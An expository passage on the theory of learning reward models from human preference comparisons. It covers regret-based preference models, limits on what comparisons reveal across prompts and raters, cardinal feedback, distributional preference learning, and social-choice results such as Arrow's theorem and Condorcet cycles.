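All of this assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward collected in it, which researchers call the partial return. Suppose our delivery van receives a reward of −1 for each step and starts five squares from its destination. In one clip it drives two squares towards the destination, and in another it drives two squares away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. Most people would presumably choose the clip in which the van drives towards its destination.

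*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge by regret instead. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward the agent can still collect from a given position. At the start, $V^*$ is −5. After driving towards the destination the van is three squares away, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. After driving away it is seven squares away, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. When luck plays a part, the full definition judges each action by its expected result, so buying a losing lottery ticket is no worse than buying a winning one.

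The proof that regret identifies the optimal policies uses the fact that a clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. If people choose the clip with less regret more than half the time, and the data cover every possible pair of clips, then the top-ranked clips are exactly those containing only optimal actions. Together, these clips show which actions are optimal in every state. The proof works whether or not people make mistakes, so it avoids the problem with the perfectly consistent rater. It also avoids the problem with the added constant, because rewarding the van for continuing to drive would change which clips have zero regret.

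The same researchers tested both accounts on people, using a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, with smaller gains and losses for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. The participants learned these payoffs as sums of money and practised driving the van. The researchers removed the data of anyone who seemed not to understand the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

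| Model of choice | Average loss on unseen choices (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted people's choices slightly better than partial return did. The losses correspond to a probability of about 57% for a typical choice under regret and 54% under partial return. Both models led to near-optimal driving with roughly 180 or more preferences, but the regret model did so more often with fewer.

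The researchers had chosen some of the clips specifically to help the partial return model. Without those clips, the model produced policies worse than driving at random. But this is one small game, and people knew the payoffs. Regret also requires people to recognise good play, and few could identify the best next move in a task they don't understand.

Researchers' instructions also affect what people compare. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. These instructions probably pushed people towards judging clips by partial return.

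Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this kind of influence. People's choices closely followed either model of choice when the researchers displayed the relevant quantity beside each clip or trained people to judge by it. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect, significant only in some settings. In a follow-up, the researchers trained people on one task and tested them on a new one. People trained to use one of the models no longer followed it in the new task, perhaps because applying it there was too tiring.

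Developers can get people to express their preferences the way the model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people. This is meant to leave what people want unchanged, which is easier to check in a game with known payoffs than in a conversation.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Developers usually assume that people's preferences follow partial return, even though regret seems to describe them better. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what the software learns if that assumption is wrong. They argue that it learns the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best available one. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. For the van, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, because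 the van wastes one step and needs another to come back.

The standard method then treats this advantage as a reward and trains a policy to maximise its total. If the advantage is exact, the optimal policies stay the same, because no policy can collect more than 0 in total and a policy that always takes the best action collects exactly 0.

Learning can even become faster, because the agent gets feedback on a mistake immediately instead of through lost reward later. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the partial return assumption has worked so well in practice. Reinforcement learning is then unnecessary in principle, because an agent could take the action with the highest advantage at each step.

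Errors in the learned advantage can be more serious. Suppose every score is 1.5 too high, which equal-length comparisons can't rule out. A step towards the destination now scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step still drives straight to the destination. But an agent that maximises total reward can drive one square away and back forever, gaining 1 each time. If the scores are too low, this second agent may end an episode that it should continue.

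Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the learned advantage in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks with simulated preferences. Performance differed in 75 runs. They had predicted which method would do better based on whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop, and they were right in 73 of those runs. When they added clips that continue after the end of an episode with no further reward, the best score in each state moved closer to 0 but did not reach it.

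The same question arises for chatbots. Developers typically train them as if each response were a complete task, even when the conversation will continue. Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained, because rewards in a longer task should normally add up over all the turns.

If people judge by regret, choosing the highest-scoring response at each turn is the right policy, because their judgments already take account of where each response is likely to lead. The training code can stay the same, and for single responses the two accounts largely predict the same choices.

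The meaning of the score changes. A reward could be high for a good answer to an easy question and low for the best possible answer to a hopeless one, whereas an exact advantage would be 0 for both.

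## One model, two prompts: what unlimited comparisons leave open

Developers usually ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt, but they train one model to answer every prompt. A change that improves the model's answer to one prompt can worsen its answer to another. To decide whether the change is worth making, a developer has to know how much the improvement and the loss each matter, and she may not be able to learn this from comparisons.

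### A choice that comparisons can't settle

Suppose one prompt asks for help with a spreadsheet formula and another asks for a condolence note. Training can improve the model's answer to either prompt, but not to both. To the developer, one improvement is worth 0.1 and the other 10. People compare the old and new answers to each prompt, as many times as we like, and always prefer the new one.

If the better formula is worth 10, the developer should choose the model that writes it. If the better note is worth 10, she should choose the other model. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so any method that relies on them alone makes the same choice in both and is wrong in one. Tossing a coin would gain 5.05 on average, about half the best possible gain, and no method can guarantee more.

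Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, formalize this problem by proving that no method that uses only comparisons between responses can pick the best available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The preference in their theorem is the developer's own, so the result doesn't depend on people disagreeing.

They also work out what the data would have to determine. Under conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, the value of a model is the sum of its expected scores over all prompts. Two score functions $r$ and $r'$ rank all models the same way exactly when

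$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x)$$

for every prompt $x$ and response $y$, where $a$ is a positive number. The constant $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt, because every model answers every prompt and so receives the same addition. The multiplier $a$ has to be the same for all prompts. Perfectly consistent comparisons don't fix it, since multiplying all the scores for the spreadsheet prompt by 100 changes none of the comparisons between its answers.

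The problem disappears if one model can give both new answers. It is less clear how often real training forces a choice between them. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began. They interpret this as a trade-off between prompts, though poor generalisation to those examples could also explain it.

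Other kinds of comparison can help. Having people compare the two whole models would settle the matter, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that a labeller might need weeks to choose between two general chatbots. People could also compare answers to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends because such answers tend to differ more in quality. If people rank our four answers, from worst to best, as old note, old formula, new formula, new note, then the note must have improved more. If they rank them as old note, new note, old formula, new formula, either gain could be larger. People would also need a common standard for judging a formula against a condolence note.

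### How far from the best model

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how much a developer can lose in this way. They treat a language model as a fixed set of circuits, or ways of answering, that it learned before preference training. This training only changes which circuit the model uses for which prompt. The model can't match every prompt to its ideal circuit because it has far too few internal representations to tell all possible prompts apart.

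They then assume ideal feedback from a labeller who never makes a mistake and will compare any two circuits' responses to any prompt, at any point in training and without limit.

The following numbers fit an example from the paper, in which a model can't distinguish three prompts and has to use the same circuit for all of them.

| Circuit | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total |
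|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The careful circuit is best overall but doesn't come first on any prompt. According to earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite, standard RLHF is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival it beats. Here the direct circuit gets 4 points, the careful one 3 and the unusual one 2, so RLHF chooses the direct circuit. A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem, because the rankings would be the same if each careful response were worth only 0.1, and in that case the direct circuit would be best.

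The general theorem covers any starting model and any method that uses only comparisons. For some objective, the best available model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. So no such method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value, such as a half or a tenth, for models of every size.

The proof is easiest to follow for a model that has 100 circuits and can't tell any prompts apart. Divide the prompts into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite circuit. Whatever the method does with the rankings, it must use at least one of these favourites no more than 10% of the time. Now suppose that this neglected circuit is worth 1 to the group that favours it, where the other circuits are worth almost nothing, and that in the other nine groups every circuit is worth about 0.01. These values are consistent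 with the rankings. The method achieves at most

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$$

on average, while always using the neglected circuit would achieve $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$, nearly six times as much.

This is a worst case, because we chose the values after seeing what the method did. It doesn't measure how far an actual chatbot falls short. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge an active debate about whether preference training only redirects existing abilities, as they assume in their model.

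The limit doesn't apply if the model can use the best circuit for each prompt, or if every response either succeeds or fails and people report ties. In the second case, each win has the same value, so counting wins is enough. Otherwise, a method can stay within a constant factor of the best value by using some ratings that show the size of preferences. A number of ratings that grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of circuits is enough.

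Zhao and colleagues suggest that this problem affects careful reasoning in practice. Reasoning models often stop to recheck a step, which wastes effort on some problems but corrects mistakes on others. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between two correct answers, one with rechecking and one without, using the instructions from InstructGPT. Even with the shortest available answer of each kind, Gemini chose the one without rechecking 72% of the time on a set of maths problems and 56% of the time on a broader benchmark. However, the study had no human judges, and comparing only correct answers leaves out the cases in which rechecking prevents a wrong one.

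### Asking how much better

Comparisons are ordinal feedback, which only ranks the responses, while cardinal feedback also gives how much better one is than another. Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal feedback by asking labellers for the most they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements. They said this took about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. The payments were hypothetical, and some judgements measured the difference in units of a reference improvement instead of money.

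In one example, the worse response to a question about data structures consisted only of a spreadsheet error message, and the labeller valued the improvement at 6.34. In another, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately but one was more formal, and the improvement was worth 0.13. On a separate set of examples, labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

The researchers fitted score differences directly to these amounts. They proved that with enough data this method finds the best model, if the amounts measure value accurately and an extra dollar is always worth the same. They also compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses the amounts.

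In the first experiment, labellers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. The version with amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases. Ordinary DPO did so in 83%, so comparisons alone were usually enough. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the version with amounts was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which may have exaggerated the difference.

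The second experiment used a reward model as the source of exact sizes, and the version with amounts achieved a 50% higher average reward. The third used the labellers' judgements to train a chatbot:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
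| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Using the amounts made the model better on the differences people valued most and worse on style, as one would hope. But both versions were close to chance overall. Whitfill and Slocum describe the result in the last row as almost 55% more wins, which is correct, but the increase is 2.1 percentage points.

### Reading size from inconsistent choices

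The main reply to both impossibility results is that real people make mistakes. If those mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, their frequency shows how much better one answer is than another, as in the earlier example of the safe option and the gamble. People then choose an answer that is 0.1 better about 52.5% of the time, and one that is 10 better about 99.995% of the time. A few dozen comparisons on each prompt would almost certainly show which of our two improvements is larger.

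Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove a general version of this. If developers know the curve that turns a difference in reward into a choice probability, and the curve is never too flat, comparisons are enough to learn a policy as close to optimal as they like. People compare a new run with a fixed reference run many times, and the curve is used to convert how often they prefer the new run into a reward difference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) likewise concludes that many Bradley–Terry comparisons of each pair would identify the best option if everyone shared the same values.

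So noisy comparisons can determine the best model, but only if the noise means the same thing everywhere. Let $k$ be people's sensitivity to a difference in value:

$$P(\text{new} \succ \text{old}) = \sigma(k \times \text{gain})$$

*MixDPO* (2026) points out that existing methods typically use one value of $k$ for all their data, which assumes that people are equally decisive regardless of the prompt or who is judging. Suppose $k$ is 10 for formulas, where mistakes are easy to spot, and 0.1 for condolence notes. If the new formula is better by 0.1 and the new note by 10, people choose the new answer 73% of the time in both cases, so the comparisons are again identical even though the note improved 100 times as much.

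In a more serious example from Whitfill and Slocum, nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are almost the same, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so developers can't observe a frequency and have to rely on the model to generalise from similar pairs.

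Their statistical evidence against the Bradley–Terry model is weaker. They found that the amounts people stated didn't follow a logistic distribution. But the model's logistic curve describes repeated choices between one pair of responses, and it doesn't restrict how quality differences vary between pairs.

The shape of the curve can also change which option ranks higher. In an example from Wang and colleagues, people prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 70% of the time, outcome 2 to outcome 3 80% of the time, and outcome 1 to outcome 3 90.3% of the time. A logistic curve fits these frequencies with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 for the three outcomes, and a different curve fits them with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of outcome 1 and a 39% chance of outcome 3 is worth −0.024 under the first set of scores and 0.005 under the second, so it ranks below outcome 2 with the logistic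 curve and above it with the other. (The paper's appendix has the 61% and 39% the wrong way round.)

Even the Bradley–Terry model doesn't determine which number is the value. Lambert gives an equivalent form in which each response has a positive strength $p = e^r$, and people choose A over B with probability $p_A/(p_A + p_B)$. If the developer wants to maximise strength, choices reveal only the ratios between strengths. Whether the formula's strength rises from 0.1 to 0.2 or the note's rises from 10 to 20, the improved version would win two-thirds of comparisons with the old one, although the note's gain is 100 times the formula's. Zhao and colleagues prove that when strength is the value to be maximised, the worst-case shortfall grows roughly in proportion to the number of circuits.

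It is also somewhat unclear what inconsistent choices measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labellers' answers often don't represent any real preference. If so, an even split might mean only that people had no opinion. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead infers strength of preference from response times, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger.

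### Choosing between gambles

Comparisons can reveal the size of a preference, even when the answers contain no noise, if people compare gambles. For example, the developer could choose between getting the better formula for certain and a 1% chance of getting the better note. If the formula is worth 0.1 to her and the note 10, she finds these equally good, because 1% of 10 is 0.1. If the values are swapped, she takes the formula.

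Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses such choices to construct a utility function. For the person who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, we can set the apple's utility to 1 and the chocolate's to 0. If she finds the banana as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, the banana's utility is 0.7. Independence lets us replace the banana with this gamble wherever it appears, so she ranks all gambles by their expected utility. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but once we make it, her preferences determine every other utility.

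Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between gambles over whole runs are enough to determine the optimal policies in a fixed environment. For a language model, the gambles have to involve different prompts, because gambles between answers to one prompt fix only the relative sizes of the reward differences within that prompt. The rewards for each prompt could still be multiplied by a different number. Whitfill and Slocum suggest choices between gambles as a format for future work. Labellers may find these choices difficult, because few people have a clear view on whether a better formula is worth a 1% or a 2% chance of a better condolence note.

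Preference data can therefore determine the best response to every prompt without determining the best model, if no available model gives all of those responses. Training then has to trade off some prompts against others, and the mix of prompts in the data can affect how it does this. The engineer with the heating system had to write down how much a degree of error mattered compared with a unit of effort, but a developer who uses only comparisons can make the equivalent decision without noticing.

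## Raters who want different things

The spreadsheet formula and the condolence note are an example of two prompts competing with each other. People can also disagree about which answer to a single prompt is better, and a reward model still gives each answer one score for everyone.

Suppose 55% of raters value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.9, while the other 45% value Y at 1 and X at 0. The average values are

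$$X:\; 0.55 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0 = 0.55 \qquad Y:\; 0.55 \times 0.9 + 0.45 \times 1 = 0.945$$

If each rater always picks her favourite, X wins 55% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts X ahead by $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. The lead is narrow, but a policy that maximises the score gives X every time. Almost half of people then get an answer that is worthless to them, and the rest gain only 0.1 each. More data wouldn't change this, because the reward model already predicts the win rate exactly.

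Mistakes would help here, as they did with the gambles. If every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with her own values, the majority picks X 52% of the time and the minority picks it 27% of the time. X then wins only 41% of all comparisons, so Y gets the higher score. X scores higher again if raters are more than about 23 times as sensitive to differences in value, because the majority then picks X at least 91% of the time.

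*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic version. A company trains a chatbot to advise American school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for poorer students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant may never hear of it.

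### What the fitted score counts

The students' income affects their choices, but the reward model's input is only the prompt and the response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context. It includes who the rater is, which instructions she followed, and anything else that influenced her but isn't in the input.

They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks responses by Borda count, the voting rule from the last section that counts how many rivals an option beats. The theorem assumes that people compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can give each response any score. At the best fit, no small change to the score of a response $y$ reduces the loss. Without a penalty on large scores, this means that its predicted wins equal its actual wins:

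$$\sum_z \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \sum_z P(y \succ z)$$

The sums run over all responses $z$, and $y$ against itself counts as half a win. The left side is the same increasing function of $r_y$ for every response, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this order matches the order of average values if people's disagreements about each response are independent and have the same distribution, apart from some unusual distributions. In our example the distributions differ, because people disagree far more about X than about Y.

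In general, no method can rank options by their average value to raters from comparisons alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, and B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest. B is better on average. If B is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the rest, A is better on average. The comparisons split evenly in both cases.

### A third answer changes the winner

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers people see. If we add Z, a slightly worse wording of Y, the majority ranks the answers X, Y, Z and the minority ranks them Y, Z, X.

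| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 55% | 55% | 110% |
| Y | 45% | – | 100% | 145% |
| Z | 45% | 0% | – | 45% |

The fitted score of Y is now about 0.53 above that of X. Nobody has changed her mind about X or Y, and nobody prefers Z to Y, yet the optimal answer has switched from X to Y. If we had added a slightly worse wording of X instead, X would have stayed ahead.

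The switch happens to favour the answer with the higher average value, but it can also favour one with a lower average. In a counterexample from Siththaranjan and colleagues with three answers, a majority prefers the answer with the higher average value in every pair, but the answer with the highest average comes second once people compare all three.

Near-copies are common because language models often word the same answer in many ways. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. Developers who use it have to decide how to measure similarity.

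Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In our example, X wins both of its contests, so it becomes optimal again even though the answers and raters haven't changed.

Raters can also exploit the rule by lying. If everyone in the majority falsely claims to prefer Z to Y, Y's total falls to 90%, Z's rises to 100%, and X wins with 110%. Every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards lying, so switching rules doesn't remove the problem entirely.

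### Helpful or harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic to test the effect of hidden context. For half of the comparisons, raters had picked the more helpful response, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, without including the criterion in the models' input.

They then scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher, and how often it agreed with human raters about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

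| Reward model | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, trained on helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, trained on harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, trained on both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, trained on both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-point distribution, trained on both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
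| Ten-point distribution, trained on both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last four rows show the proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that raters disagree about the response. The cautious versions rank responses by the first percentile of this distribution, so a response that is helpful by one criterion and terrible by the other ranks low. Predicting a distribution reduced the preference for harmful responses only when the researchers also ranked responses in this cautious way.

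The method detected the mixture of criteria. In the version that predicts a mean and a spread, the responses explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

The researchers had made this mixture harder to separate. In the original dataset, the two halves contained different kinds of prompts, so a reward model could guess from the prompt which criterion applied. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them.

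A predicted distribution can't always identify the divisive answer. In the example with only X and Y, the 55% win rate fits equally well whether people split over X and all find Y mediocre, or split over Y and all find X mediocre. A cautious developer would choose Y in the first case and X in the second. Comparisons with other answers may help, but Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method recovers the true distribution.

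### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about rules for combining people's rankings into one. He required a rule to work for any set of individual rankings and always produce a complete, transitive ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the rule must rank A above B. The order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always decide.

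This does not prove that people who disagree have no best answer. A Borda count always produces a ranking, with at least one answer at the top. It violates independence, which is why adding Z could reverse the order of X and Y. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, conclude that anyone combining rankings has to weaken independence to avoid dictatorships and vetoes. Many rules do this, and they can produce different results from the same rankings.

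In their example, 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place rankings, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked Pairs drops the narrowest majority when majorities conflict (the next section explains how this happens). Here it drops the majority for A over B, so B wins. Each option is therefore optimal under one of the three rules.

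Developers can calculate both the Borda count and Ranked Pairs from the share of people who prefer each option in each pair, so the data RLHF normally collects doesn't determine which of the two rules to use. Instant runoff needs more information, because it depends on how many people rank each option first.

### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

A real reward model can't set each response's score independently. It has to score responses that weren't in its training data, so it relies on features that responses share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that scoring this way can violate even the unanimity condition.

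In a hypothetical example, a reward model scores a condolence note by a weighted sum of its length and warmth. Notes A and B are both one unit warmer than a standard note, but A is two units longer than the standard note and B is one unit longer. Sixty per cent of raters like length a little and warmth a lot, so they rank A first, then B, then the standard note. The other 40% want short notes and don't care about warmth, so they rank the notes in the reverse order.

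Every pair splits 60 to 40. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts B exactly halfway between the other two, with a weight of about 0.27 on length and no weight on warmth.

Now someone writes a note that is slightly shorter than the standard one but warmer, and the majority value the extra warmth more than the lost length. Every rater prefers the new note, but the reward model scores it lower because it is shorter.

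The proof by Ge and colleagues uses a similar example, with a near-copy of each option. Its data include the comparison on which everyone agrees, but the two options compared differ so little in their features that the comparison has little effect on the fit. The result covers a broad class of losses besides Bradley–Terry. It also shows that the fit can fail to reproduce the majority's ranking even when the model could have expressed it.

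Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures. It follows the Copeland rule as closely as the features allow and never contradicts a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical. They also treat the features as fixed, whereas developers often train the features along with the score. Halpern and colleagues report that later work found that richer kinds of reward model can also contradict a unanimous preference.

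### How much average value can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures the damage by dividing the highest achievable average utility by the average utility of the trained policy. In our first example this ratio is 0.945/0.55, or about 1.7. A method's distortion is the ratio for the worst possible population. The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that comparisons are unlimited, and that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with her own utilities. Everyone has the same sensitivity to differences, which the paper calls β. (This isn't the β that set the strength of the penalty in the first section.)

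Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 10 and there are many possible answers. About 4.8% of people value one of them at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and the rest at 0.01. People's choices then split 50–50 on every pair of answers. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can pick out the first answer, even though its average utility is 0.048, about five times that of any other.

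In general, if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 for a β of 1 and 5.0 for a β of 10, so the loss can be larger when people choose more consistently. If people make several comparisons each, the same limit still applies to methods that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other by majority. RLHF is one of these.

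The bounds are as follows. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF, and the next section explains Nash learning.

| Method | Free to move away from the reference policy | Limited KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least $(1 - o(1))\,\beta$, at most $O(\beta^2)$ | at least $e^{\Omega(\beta)}$, or unbounded |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $(\tfrac{1}{2} + o(1))\,\beta$ | $(\tfrac{1}{2} + o(1))\,\beta$ |
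| Any method, one comparison per person | at least $(\tfrac{1}{2} + o(1))\,\beta$ | at least $(\tfrac{1}{2} + o(1))\,\beta$ |

Here $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as β grows, $O(\beta^2)$ means growth no faster than a multiple of $\beta^2$, and $e^{\Omega(\beta)}$ means at least exponential growth. The unbounded case can arise when the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently.

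The exponential loss arises when people mostly compare answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The fitted model is then accurate for those answers and poor for the common ones, but a policy that must stay close to the reference can choose only among the common ones. The paper leaves open whether RLHF performs as badly when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself. Like the limits in the last section, these bounds describe worst cases.

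### One rule for everyone, or several models

Conitzer and colleagues, including Lambert, want developers to choose the aggregation rule openly. In one of their proposals, a jury of raters ranks the same responses, a stated voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, and developers combine the predictions for a representative population. Neither proposal determines which rule is right, but people could see the rule and argue about it.

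The alternative is to give different groups different answers. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up. If a chatbot knew which group each user belonged to, it could give X to the majority and Y to the minority, for an average value of 1. Giving everyone Y achieves 0.945, so in this example most of the gain over giving everyone X comes from switching everyone to Y.

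However, Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate models may divide people unnecessarily, that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals may conflict. Personal reward models also seem unsuitable when an answer affects someone other than the user, such as when the user asks for help harming someone.

Developers would also need to know which raters want what. With only one comparison per person, they can't tell a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong, opposing preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater, under certain assumptions about the structure of their preferences.

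Agreement rates make it hard to tell how much people disagree. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed about 67% of the time in 2025. For a single pair of responses, that rate would arise if every labeller had a 79% chance of choosing the same one of the two, or if 79% of labellers always preferred one response and the rest always preferred the other. Only the second case is a conflict between people. Asking the same person again would help distinguish these cases.

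Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked directly for distinct rankings behind the choices in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Their human data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The choices looked like a mixture of about 2.6 rankings. These dilemmas involve unusually sharp moral conflict, so the figure may not apply to ordinary chatbot prompts.

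Replacing the people with an AI rater doesn't guarantee a single ranking either. On the same dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues found the equivalent of 1 to 4.9 rankings within individual language models.

Most of the results Halpern and colleagues survey are theorems about idealised raters. The theorems give reasons to expect pluralistic methods to help, but don't measure how much users would benefit. The jailbreak experiment is more direct evidence, though it involved two labelling criteria rather than two groups of people.

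Even with exact data on how much each person values each answer, a developer would still have to choose a rule for combining those values. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The two answers tie if people's values are averaged, but the first ranks higher if they are multiplied.

Even the average depends on how we compare one person's units of utility with another's, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't determine. We assumed that a value of 1 means the same to everyone. Suppose the developer instead gives each rater's better answer a 1 and her worse answer a 0, so that stronger preferences don't count for more. Then X averages 0.55 and Y averages 0.45, so X becomes the best answer. Each rule has an optimum, but the raters' comparisons don't determine which rule the developer should use.

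## Three answers that beat each other in a circle

The 23 voters in the last section prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. No order of the three options agrees with all three majorities, so every voting rule has to override one of them.

Three raters are enough to produce a circle. Suppose one ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

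A score that matched these majorities would have to satisfy

$$r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$$

which is impossible. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, though each pair actually splits two to one. Every policy is then optimal, because the score contains nothing of what the raters said.

### When the wins are unequal

Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. If they compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

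| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The fit predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairs. The order A, B, C would contradict only one majority, but the fit ranks answers by their total wins (the Borda count), and A's large win over B puts A well ahead. A policy that maximises the score always gives A, even though 60% of people prefer C to A.

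The top answer also depends on which pairs people compare. If they hardly ever compare A with B, the fit can match the other two results almost exactly, and it puts B first. If they hardly ever compare B with C, it puts C first. Any of the three answers can therefore be optimal even if everyone's preferences stay the same. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a reward model depends on which responses people compared. A model that predicts each choice directly from the pair doesn't depend on this, at least with unlimited data.

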